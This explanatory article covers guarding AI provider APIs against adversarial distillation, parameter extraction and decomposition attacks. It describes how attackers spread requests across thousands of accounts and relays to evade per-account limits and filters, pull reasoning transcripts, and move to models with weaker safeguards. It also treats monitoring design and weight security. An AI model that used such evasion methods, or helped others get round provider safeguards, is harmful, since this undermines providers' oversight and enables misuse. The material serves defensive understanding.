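# Treating API Behaviour as Part of an AI Provider's Security Boundary

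## What does it mean to treat API behaviour as part of the security boundary?

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to them this way. A customer's software sends text over the internet, the model runs on servers belonging to the company or a cloud firm, and the customer receives an answer but never the model itself. A customer who collects enough answers can still use them to build a rival model, or combine them into help that the company would have refused to give all at once. Treating API behaviour as part of the security boundary means guarding against such customers by monitoring what their requests add up to, across many accounts if necessary, as well as securing the servers.

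The model's weights stay on the servers. They are a very large file of numbers whose values are set by training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider (the company that sells access). Text goes in and out as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers generally charge by the token. An account is a provider's record of a customer. It links an email address, a means of payment and one or more API keys, which are secret strings that the customer's software attaches to each request. One person can open fifty accounts, and four hundred employees of a company may share one. A relay, meaning a reseller or proxy service, forwards other people's requests through accounts it controls, so the name on the account may not belong to anyone making the requests.

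A security boundary is the line between what a system trusts and what it checks. Components inside it accept what they receive from each other, but anything from outside has to be checked first. For example, a website that inspects the text in a form before passing it to a database has put a boundary between the form and the database. A boundary doesn't have to follow the walls of a building or the edge of a network. The entry for *boundary* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary begins with the "physical or logical perimeter of a system" but also allows for boundaries that follow operational or jurisdictional control. Someone has to choose where the boundary goes, and may choose the wrong place.

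### Ten thousand questions

AI providers have usually drawn the security boundary around their servers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that US companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect model weights from theft. Customers reach the model through an API, where the provider checks the key to identify the account and usually runs a per-request filter, a safeguard that judges each request or conversation without considering others. If the text looks acceptable, the model answers and the provider checks nothing further. This arrangement has advantages: it is fast, it lets the provider keep very little of what customers write, and when it blocks something, the reason lies in text the customer has just sent.

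Suppose someone wants the model's answers to 10,000 questions about tax law to train another model. If all the questions come from one account in a week, when ordinary accounts send a few dozen, that account is easy to spot. But the same person could open 1,000 accounts and ask ten questions from each. A per-request filter would be no more likely to block the questions than before, because they haven't changed. The answers would also be the same, apart from the randomness in how models choose words, and just as useful for training once collected. Each account's record, however, would look like that of an ordinary user with a few questions about tax.

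Lowering the limit per account does little to stop an attacker as long as accounts are cheap, because the attacker can open more of them. With a limit of *T* questions a week, collecting *N* answers in a week takes *N*/*T* accounts. For 10,000 answers, a limit of 100 means 100 accounts, a limit of ten means 1,000, and a limit of five means 2,000. Lowering the limit from ten to five doubles what the attacker must spend on accounts, but it also cuts off every honest customer who has more than five questions a week.

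The spread-out version still leaves a trace, because someone comparing the records might wonder why a thousand accounts took up tax law in the same week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) starts from this situation, in which each account looks ordinary and payment and network records don't connect them, but the provider still has every query. To use those queries, the provider needs a stateful monitor, a safeguard that keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones. Cross-account monitoring is stateful monitoring that compares or combines activity from different accounts. Its target is a campaign, meaning all the requests that one party sends in pursuit of a goal, through however many accounts. Linkage is evidence that the same party controls separate accounts or receives the answers they collect.

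Providers lock up a model's weights largely to keep control of what the model can do, and they can lose part of that control through their own API. One can object that preventing this isn't security in the usual sense, since the customer has a working key and may be paying the bill. In the campaign that OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes, the operators broke no encryption and compromised no database. CNAS adds that evidence of such conduct fits awkwardly into existing schemes for sharing cyber-threat information, because it concerns the abuse of a commercial service, without malware or network intrusion. Perhaps "fraud control" would be a better name. There is also a real difference in how abuse is detected, because a key is either valid or it isn't, whereas a judgement about a pattern of requests is a matter of probability and will sometimes be wrong.

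### Distillation and split tasks

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses the standard terms "teacher" for the model that produces the data and "student" for the model that learns from it. Someone writes many prompts, records the teacher's responses, and adjusts the student's weights until its responses are similar. The choice of prompts largely determines which skills the student learns. The simplest training material is the teacher's finished answers, but the teacher can also grade the student's attempts or remove errors from the student's training data. The teacher's reasoning transcript, the working it writes before its final answer, is especially valuable because it can include steps that the answer leaves out, so providers often withhold or summarise it.

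Distillation is ordinary practice when the teacher's owner agrees to it. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, and some offer customers tools for doing it. Adversarial distillation is distillation without the provider's permission. Published definitions differ on what else it requires. OpenAI describes it as "the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning", while Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the campaigns as covert and industrial in scale. CNAS confines the term to extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary, which would exclude a domestic competitor doing the same thing. Permission is what matters to a provider deciding what to guard against, because the nationality of the student's owner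 doesn't change what leaves through the API.

Providers have a commercial reason to object to distillation, but they also give a safety reason, which is that a student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without the safeguards around them. OpenAI gives the example of a student that learns cyber skills from a teacher and then helps with attacks that the teacher would have refused to assist. This is hard to filter because every question may be harmless, and the misuse happens later, when someone uses the answers to train a student on their own computers.

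A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and combines the answers elsewhere. A burglar might ask one museum guide when the building closes, another which door the staff use, and a third how much a certain bronze weighs, without saying anything very alarming to any of them. An attacker can send the parts to an AI model in one conversation, in several, or from separate accounts. The parts can be actions as well as questions, since many models now work as agents that run commands and operate other software. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks spread across separate accounts, where each transcript appears benign but the whole is harmful. However accurate it is, a monitor that scores one transcript at a time has little evidence of such an attack, because the purpose emerges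 when the parts are combined.

Distillation requires many requests, which often resemble one another because they target the same skill, whereas a decomposition attack may consist of a handful of requests with little in common on the surface. Distillation also gives a provider more time to respond. Training a student model takes a great many answers, so a provider that notices in the third week can still withhold the rest. For a cyberattack split across requests, Brown and colleagues insist on real-time detection, since otherwise the attack succeeds.

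### Where a provider can look

A provider can examine API requests one at a time or many together. Examining them together reveals things that individual requests don't, and it generally means storing and combining more of what customers write.

| Level | What the provider examines | What it can notice | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One prompt and its answer | An openly harmful question; an attempt to draw out hidden reasoning | Anything that depends on a second request |
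| Conversation | Every turn of one exchange | A harmful task that builds up step by step | Parts that sit in another conversation |
| Account | One customer record over days or weeks | Unusual volume, one narrow subject, a sudden switch to a new model | The same work spread thinly over other accounts |
| Organisation | All the accounts and keys of one customer company | Total use; a shared employer that may explain similar requests | Accounts under unrelated names |
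| All accounts | The provider's whole traffic | Many accounts with similar prompts, timing or aims | Requests that reach the model through other companies |
| Several providers | Records or warning signs that companies share | Pieces of one campaign on different services | Services that don't take part in the sharing |

CNAS sorts the available evidence into four kinds: what the user requests, who the user is (keys, payment details, account age), where on the network the traffic comes from, and how the user behaves over time. A provider can see what is being requested from a single prompt, but it needs a history of requests to assess behaviour. It can detect some behaviour, such as the use of the same template in many accounts, only by comparing accounts.

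Comparing requests across accounts can greatly change how a provider interprets a prompt. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Many people write similar prompts. But when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability, the most likely explanation is that someone is collecting training data.

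The organisation level gets less attention, and much of its value is in clearing people of suspicion. For example, knowing that forty accounts all belong to one insurer's claims department explains why they send identical templates, which would otherwise look suspicious.

Even a developer that monitors all its accounts together may not see all use of its model, because customers can often reach the model through a cloud platform such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services instead. A request for Anthropic's model Claude made through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it, as CNAS explains. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer, so Anthropic's limited view is partly the intended result of a privacy protection. Routing services scatter the activity further by passing a customer's requests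 on to several model hosts, and they can present their own credentials in place of the customer's. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends that companies correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and these routing services.

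Providers can defend at more than one level. OpenAI describes classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) and API-level protections alongside investigations into coordinated extraction attempts. Filtering each request is still the quickest way to stop an openly harmful one.

### False alarms and misses

This kind of monitoring goes wrong when it flags a legitimate request, account or period of time (a false positive), or when it misses all or part of a campaign (a false negative).

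False positives arise partly because ordinary users act alike without meaning to. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, as Khilar observes, and a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. Suppose a rule flags any group of 500 or more accounts that start asking about the same narrow subject within a week. It would catch the earlier example of 1,000 accounts asking ten tax law questions each, but it would also flag 700 accountancy students in the week before an exam. Raising the threshold to 1,500 would spare the students but miss the campaign. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

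The trade-off is worse than it looks from the percentages because campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a campaign, and a monitor flags 90% of the campaign's accounts and 1% of the legitimate ones. It flags 900 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about one flagged account in twelve belongs to the campaign. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the wrong flags to 999, which is still more than the correct ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged accounts. Sending ten thousand accounts to a second automated check is a nuisance, but cancelling them is much worse.

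A false positive rate also means very little unless we know what it is a share of. Khilar aims for alarms in at most 1% of the weeks that contain no campaign, or roughly one false alarm every two years. Brown and colleagues measure the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something. On a service with a million benign conversations a day, a 1% rate of this kind would mean 10,000 interrupted conversations. The two rates can't be easily converted into each other, because a single weekly alarm may put a whole list of accounts under review.

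False negatives are harder to count than false positives, because a customer who loses access by mistake can complain, but nobody reports a campaign that went unnoticed. The published totals cover only what companies detected and chose to disclose. CNAS thinks the real volume is probably far larger but can't say by how much. Researchers work around this by planting their own campaigns in recorded traffic, so they know which traffic a detector should flag, but they have to guess what a real campaign looks like.

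## How does guarding an API differ from guarding the model's weights?

A provider can identify attacks more easily when guarding its weights than when guarding an API. Few staff and programs have any reason to open the weights file, and hardly anyone has a reason to copy it out of the data centre, so either event is suspicious in itself. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, with an alarm that goes off when someone opens it, though it adds that many experts doubt such traps work. A similar trap would be hard to set in an API, because a distiller sends the same kind of requests as ordinary customers.

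### How providers protect weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
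|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Encrypted weights; a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to the weights only through restricted software; background checks on staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
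| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers |

RAND offers these measures as rough benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

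At SL3, even authorised researchers can't read the weights file directly. They work through software that runs the model and returns results. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The software must also be hard to abuse. For example, if a function returned one weight per call, a researcher could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

Confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4, protects the weights while the model is running. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, which generates the key and never releases it. That hardware runs only audited, signed code, which outputs only the model's response. RAND found overwhelming agreement that this was important, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) still find gaps in *SL5 Standard for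 AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit industry task force. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. An API provider has much the same problem with a decomposition attack.

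At SL5, the highest security level, protecting the weights is difficult to reconcile with having customers. The task force's draft places the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, which a company can use for training and internal work. The draft is mainly intended for a laboratory that gets more value from having its models do research in-house than from selling access to them. It lists the models' outputs as assets to protect, because an adversary could use them for distillation. That makes sense on a closed network, but a company with an API sells those outputs. RAND thought serving customers at SL5 would need further research, and in 2024 it considered the level unattainable for the time being.

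### The level that a laboratory meets

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it was using more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access to them. The controls were aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state attackers", a category closest to the one covered by RAND's SL3.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August 2026, explains that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its defences. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy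 work.

Neither announcement claims a RAND level. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy names RAND's SL4, but as a recommendation for the industry as a whole rather than a claim to have reached it. Companies also have a decent reason to be vague. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. Outsiders have to infer the level from lists of measures, without knowing how well any of them work. The task force aims for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

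### What leaves the building

Because weights are large, a defender can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. Security engineers call this an egress limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits "one of the most straightforward and effective defenses", although a thief who can compress the weights has less data to move.

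At SL3, RAND would let researchers run any code on the weights in a secure environment if its total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world. RAND suggests a total of 5% a year, with hardware such as low-bandwidth cables enforcing the limit. As a safety margin, it also suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief might keep only four bits of each weight or find part of a model useful.

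Here is the arithmetic for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each:

- The weights take up about 1,000 GB.
- A billion output tokens, at about four bytes of text each, take up about 4 GB.
- The tokens therefore amount to 0.4% of the size of the weights.

A billion tokens is a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which would be a substantial set of training data. An SL4 limit of 5% would allow 50 GB a year to leave, so the distiller's 4 GB would use 8% of the allowance. With RAND's safety margin, the allowance falls to 5 GB, which is still enough for the distiller. The 10,000 tax law answers from earlier, at 500 tokens each, would come to only 20 MB.

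The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 were much larger, with more than 16 million exchanges in total. If each answer had 1,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't give the length), the text would come to about 64 GB, over the 50 GB allowance. Shouldn't the limit catch that?

An egress limit probably wouldn't stop distillation, because ordinary customers also need their answers. Suppose they receive a billion tokens a day in total. That is 4 GB a day, or 1,460 GB a year, which is more than the model itself, and it would use up a 50 GB allowance in under two weeks. The provider would have to raise the limit to keep the service running, and even a 64 GB distillation campaign would then be only about 4% of the year's traffic. The small size of the stolen data helps a distiller, but it helps more that the data is the same kind of text ordinary customers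 receive, because a byte count can't show whether a customer will read the text or train on it.

This conflict with ordinary use may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the output text, which shrinks much more easily than weights do, so that a provider can set a tighter limit without cutting anyone off. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes monitoring traffic and recommends letting a message leave the server only if it matches an incoming request. Both ideas make it harder to smuggle weights out among the answers. Neither does much about distillation, because a distiller sends real requests and wants the real answers, which compression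 is meant to let through.

### Intruders and customers

Someone stealing weights is usually an intruder, who has to find a way in, or an insider, who has to abuse access the company gave them for something else. The company can therefore refuse access by default and make exceptions for people it has checked. RAND's SL3 measures include background checks on all employees and further screening every six months for those with access to the weights. An API provider accepts people by default because it wants customers, and it will know little about most of them beyond an email address and a means of payment.

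The difference matters a great deal for limits on individual accounts. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month and capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. One dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to get the 1,000 GB model out. All 50 working together would need 20 months, or two if a tenth of the data were enough. Two months is uncomfortably short, but all 50 vetted colleagues would have to join the plot without anyone reporting it. A provider can't cap a public API at 50 customers, so the limit fails there for the same reason as with the tax questions.

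Weights also tend to be stolen all at once. On an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second, 1,000 GB takes about 13 minutes to transfer. Even a partial copy may be useful to a thief. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

A distiller gains only a little from each answer, so they have to keep querying the API even to copy the current model, and each query gives the provider another chance to notice. Someone who steals the weights has to break in again only if they want a newer version. A distiller also can't collect answers from a new model until the provider releases it. When Anthropic released one in the middle of a distillation campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

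After a model's weights are stolen, the provider can fix the vulnerability and look for the thief, but it can't disable the stolen copy the way someone can disable a stolen password by changing it. The copy runs without the provider, so changing the original doesn't affect it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

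A provider that discovers distillation can close accounts or change what the API returns, including how much of the reasoning transcript it shows, but it can't take back answers it has already given. Closing accounts doesn't necessarily stop a campaign for long. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a 2026 Just Security article arguing for government sanctions, notes that campaign operators replaced banned accounts within hours. The provider can still withhold future answers, whereas it has nothing left to withhold from someone who already has the weights.

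Guarding an API and guarding the weights overlap somewhat in practice. RAND's report on protecting weights lists distillation among its 38 attack methods, since a good enough imitation might satisfy a thief who can't get the original. Its SL3 measures include monitoring for queries that look like distillation. RAND also recommends monitoring across accounts, adding up unusual behaviour from all users so that the provider can spot an attack that uses many fictitious ones. However, the report excludes misuse of legitimate APIs from its scope, so it is much less useful to a provider worried about someone splitting a cyberattack across accounts.

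### A stolen copy and a distilled model

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, with all its capabilities, including ones the thief hasn't thought to ask about. The thief still needs computers to run it and has to know the architecture (how the parts of the model fit together), but RAND thinks an attacker might work that out from the structure of the weights. The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model.

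A distiller starts with a student model and has to pay to train it. A campaign that collects many programming answers may make the student good at programming without improving it much in medicine. According to Just Security, the student's gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being targeted, the student's architecture and how well its owner can use the data. A laboratory that is good at training models will get more from the same answers than a beginner.

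Early research made distillation look rather weak. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the students were small by today's standards and distillers now collect more than finished answers. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted reasoning, tool use and programming, and in one of them the operators had Claude grade responses against a rubric to help train a student by trial and error. The student is still not a copy of the original model, but a distiller may only want the few skills that the campaign targeted.

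Just Security also reports that Chinese models have lagged behind leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A laboratory that stole the latest weights would have no lag on the day of the theft, so this is evidence that distillation has been less effective than theft. The evidence is weak because the average includes models whose developers may have distilled little or nothing, and we don't know how large the gap would have been without distillation.

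Someone who steals the weights immediately escapes the provider's filters and account checks, because those run outside the model. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is partly in the weights, so the stolen copy has it too, but the thief can train it away. A student model trained on the API's answers may never acquire that tendency, which is the providers' safety objection to distillation. Providers have a commercial interest in raising this objection, but Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken safeguards. This is plausible, because a distiller collecting answers about programming has no need to collect refusals. The student's owner could still add its own safeguards.

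Distilling a model has some advantages over stealing its weights. The student can be smaller than the teacher and cheaper to run, and its owner can release it without publishing a file identical to someone else's. The distiller also learns something about training models, whereas a weight thief gets the finished model without the methods behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats those methods as something to protect separately, since they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

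### Recovering parameters through queries

A customer can sometimes recover a model's actual parameters from its answers, without training an imitation. This is called model extraction, and it is possible because every answer depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that customers of commercial prediction services could reproduce some models almost exactly. Those models had far fewer parameters than a modern language model, and the answers included precise numerical scores, so a modest number of queries could determine the parameters.

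In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. Large language models had looked much safer from extraction because they have so many parameters. RAND cites the work as a real example of extraction through ordinary API access. The last layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. It was unusually exposed because the API revealed some information about those scores, and the rest of the model remained secret.

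Suppose the trillion-parameter model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens and represents each with 10,000 numbers. Its last layer then has a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total, and nobody could run the model with that layer alone. RAND says it isn't clear that even 1% of a model's weights would be meaningfully useful, but cautions that this may change. A recovered layer does reveal some of the model's dimensions, which a provider may want to keep secret.

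After learning of the 2024 attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make it harder to carry out. RAND's SL4 measures similarly include adding a little random noise to the token probabilities that an API returns. The noise makes those probabilities less useful to honest developers, who use them for tasks such as estimating how confident a model is.

Nobody knows how much further extraction could go. The experts RAND interviewed ranged from thinking it very easy to thinking it obviously infeasible. For now, an ordinary customer can extract part of the weights, and securing the server does not prevent this. An egress limit also helps little, since the recovered billion parameters are only about 1 GB and the attacker reconstructs them from answers that the provider meant to send. The provider has to control what the API reveals and watch for customers whose queries look like extraction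 attempts.

### Where each protection stops

API monitoring is useful only while people need the API to use the model. A thief running stolen weights sends no requests to the provider, so the provider has no accounts to compare and nothing to refuse. The same is true when a company deliberately publishes its weights, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. A provider that put all its effort into watching customers could still lose its weights to one dishonest employee who copied them.

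Conversely, securing the weights does not prevent misuse through the API. A provider could keep its weights in a guarded building, on chips that never reveal them, and still sell a distiller every answer needed to train a student model. Its model could also help with each part of a cyberattack split into separate requests. Moving from SL3 to SL4 makes the weights much harder to steal, but most of the added measures have no effect on someone who uses the API as a customer.

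## What have providers found by looking across accounts?

Providers that compare accounts have found distillation campaigns that sent millions of requests. The largest Anthropic has measured collected more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its model Claude in three months. Much of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from Anthropic's descriptions of its own traffic.

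### The first disclosures

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories needed false names or someone else's accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What Anthropic says gave it away |
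|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grades for other answers; versions of politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
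| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted MiniMax's published product plans |

MiniMax sent nearly four fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three abroad, sent about 1%.

Shared payment methods and coordinated timing suggest that accounts belong to one operation, but they don't show who runs it. Anthropic identified the operators largely from request metadata, the information sent alongside a request's text. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same operators on their platforms. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow events from data collection to the model's launch.

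The number of accounts is an imprecise measure of distillation. The laboratories bought access from relays, and one relay ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, mixing distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so a single account might carry both.

In February, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and OpenAI wrote to Congress about distillation on the 12th. OpenAI's complaints go back to early 2025, when it was investigating DeepSeek and working with Microsoft to ban suspected distillers, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Google's campaign was about the size of DeepSeek's campaign against Claude and less than 1% of the size of MiniMax's. These sizes don't show which company lost more, because one of them may have looked harder.

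### The September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes the largest, with 151 million exchanges, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. To obtain Claude's reasoning transcripts, the operators added the same instruction to each request. According to Anthropic, the transcripts helped train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

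Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the laboratories were using the same relays. A provider that finds a pool of connected accounts therefore can't determine from that alone which laboratory a given request came from.

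Moonshot's campaign worked differently because its own customers wrote many of the requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded these requests to Claude and passed off the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning transcripts from them for training. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. These requests were a small part of the over 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July.

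The forwarded requests covered whatever Kimi's users needed. One user wanted an analysis of surveillance footage from Chengdu, while another was building an internal system for a state-owned company. Genuine requests from thousands of strangers would probably lack the repetition that exposed earlier campaigns, so a provider would need other evidence to connect the requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also forwarded requests, mainly from selected customers using outside coding tools. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

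A laboratory can also get training data without sending any requests of its own. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The relay sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that it exists to harvest conversations. In both cases users had ordinary reasons for their questions, so a provider might find the relay but couldn't detect the harvesting from the questions themselves.

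Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, used Claude to clean up reasoning transcripts it had already collected. It later tried to get answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, where they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic would normally see such a move in its logs only as a drop in traffic.

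Comparing accounts has exposed other kinds of abuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic notes that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In another case, an account that seemed to belong to one customer writing a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, was actually a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Because the account mixed their requests, Anthropic couldn't judge the relay by that one application or the applicant by the account's other requests.

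### Requests per account

A limit on each account would catch some of these campaigns and miss others. We can estimate which by calculating each campaign's average number of exchanges per account per day. The figures below come from Anthropic's September report, except for an earlier Alibaba count from Anthropic's letter of 10 June, cited in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

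| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | 3,500, if the number stayed the same | 92 | About 470 |
| Zhipu, cleaning transcripts in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
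| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

If a provider reviewed every account that sent more than 200 requests a day, it would notice Alibaba's accounts, which averaged more than four times that limit on the busiest day. It would not notice Moonshot's accounts, which averaged six requests a day, about what someone who occasionally uses a chatbot at work might send. To catch the average Moonshot account, the provider would have to lower the limit to five, which many of its paying customers would reach by midday.

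Alibaba would need 15,000 accounts to send 3 million requests a day under a daily limit of 200 per account. One relay was already running 20,000 accounts in February. Spreading the same traffic as thinly as Moonshot's would take 500,000 accounts. The limit therefore makes a very large campaign harder to run, but does little to hinder one of 300,000 requests.

These averages are rough, especially the one for Alibaba's three months. The figure of 3,500 accounts is from the campaign's peak, and the first pool alone was larger. With 5,000 accounts, the average would be about 330 a day, which is still over the limit. Moonshot's average doesn't show whether a few accounts were very busy while many were idle, and the same accounts may also have carried other customers' traffic. But its accounts sent an average of only 56 of the relayed requests each over the ten days, so even if every account had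 lasted a single day, the daily average would have been well below 200.

The June letter gives such a low rate for Alibaba because the calculation treats every account as active for all 45 days, while the letter's total includes any accounts that replaced banned ones. If each account had lasted three days, only about 1,700 would have been active at any time, and each would have sent roughly 380 requests a day. A provider that wants to know whether a limit would work needs to count the days each account was in use, which neither the letter nor the September report gives.

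The two counts also show how much a provider's estimate can change. If Alibaba had sent only 28.8 million requests by 5 June, at least 122 million of the later total must have come in the following eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 before. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed the first time.

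### The government's findings

The American government took up the companies' complaints. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI followed with their much more detailed advisory on 8 September.

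The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Anthropic's September report covers all of these companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

According to the agencies, the requests reached the models through developers' own APIs, cloud companies and routing services. The Chinese firms also used grey-market relays, known in the trade as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that central systems switched traffic between routes depending on availability and quotas. If so, closing one route may only move the campaign to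 another that the provider can't see.

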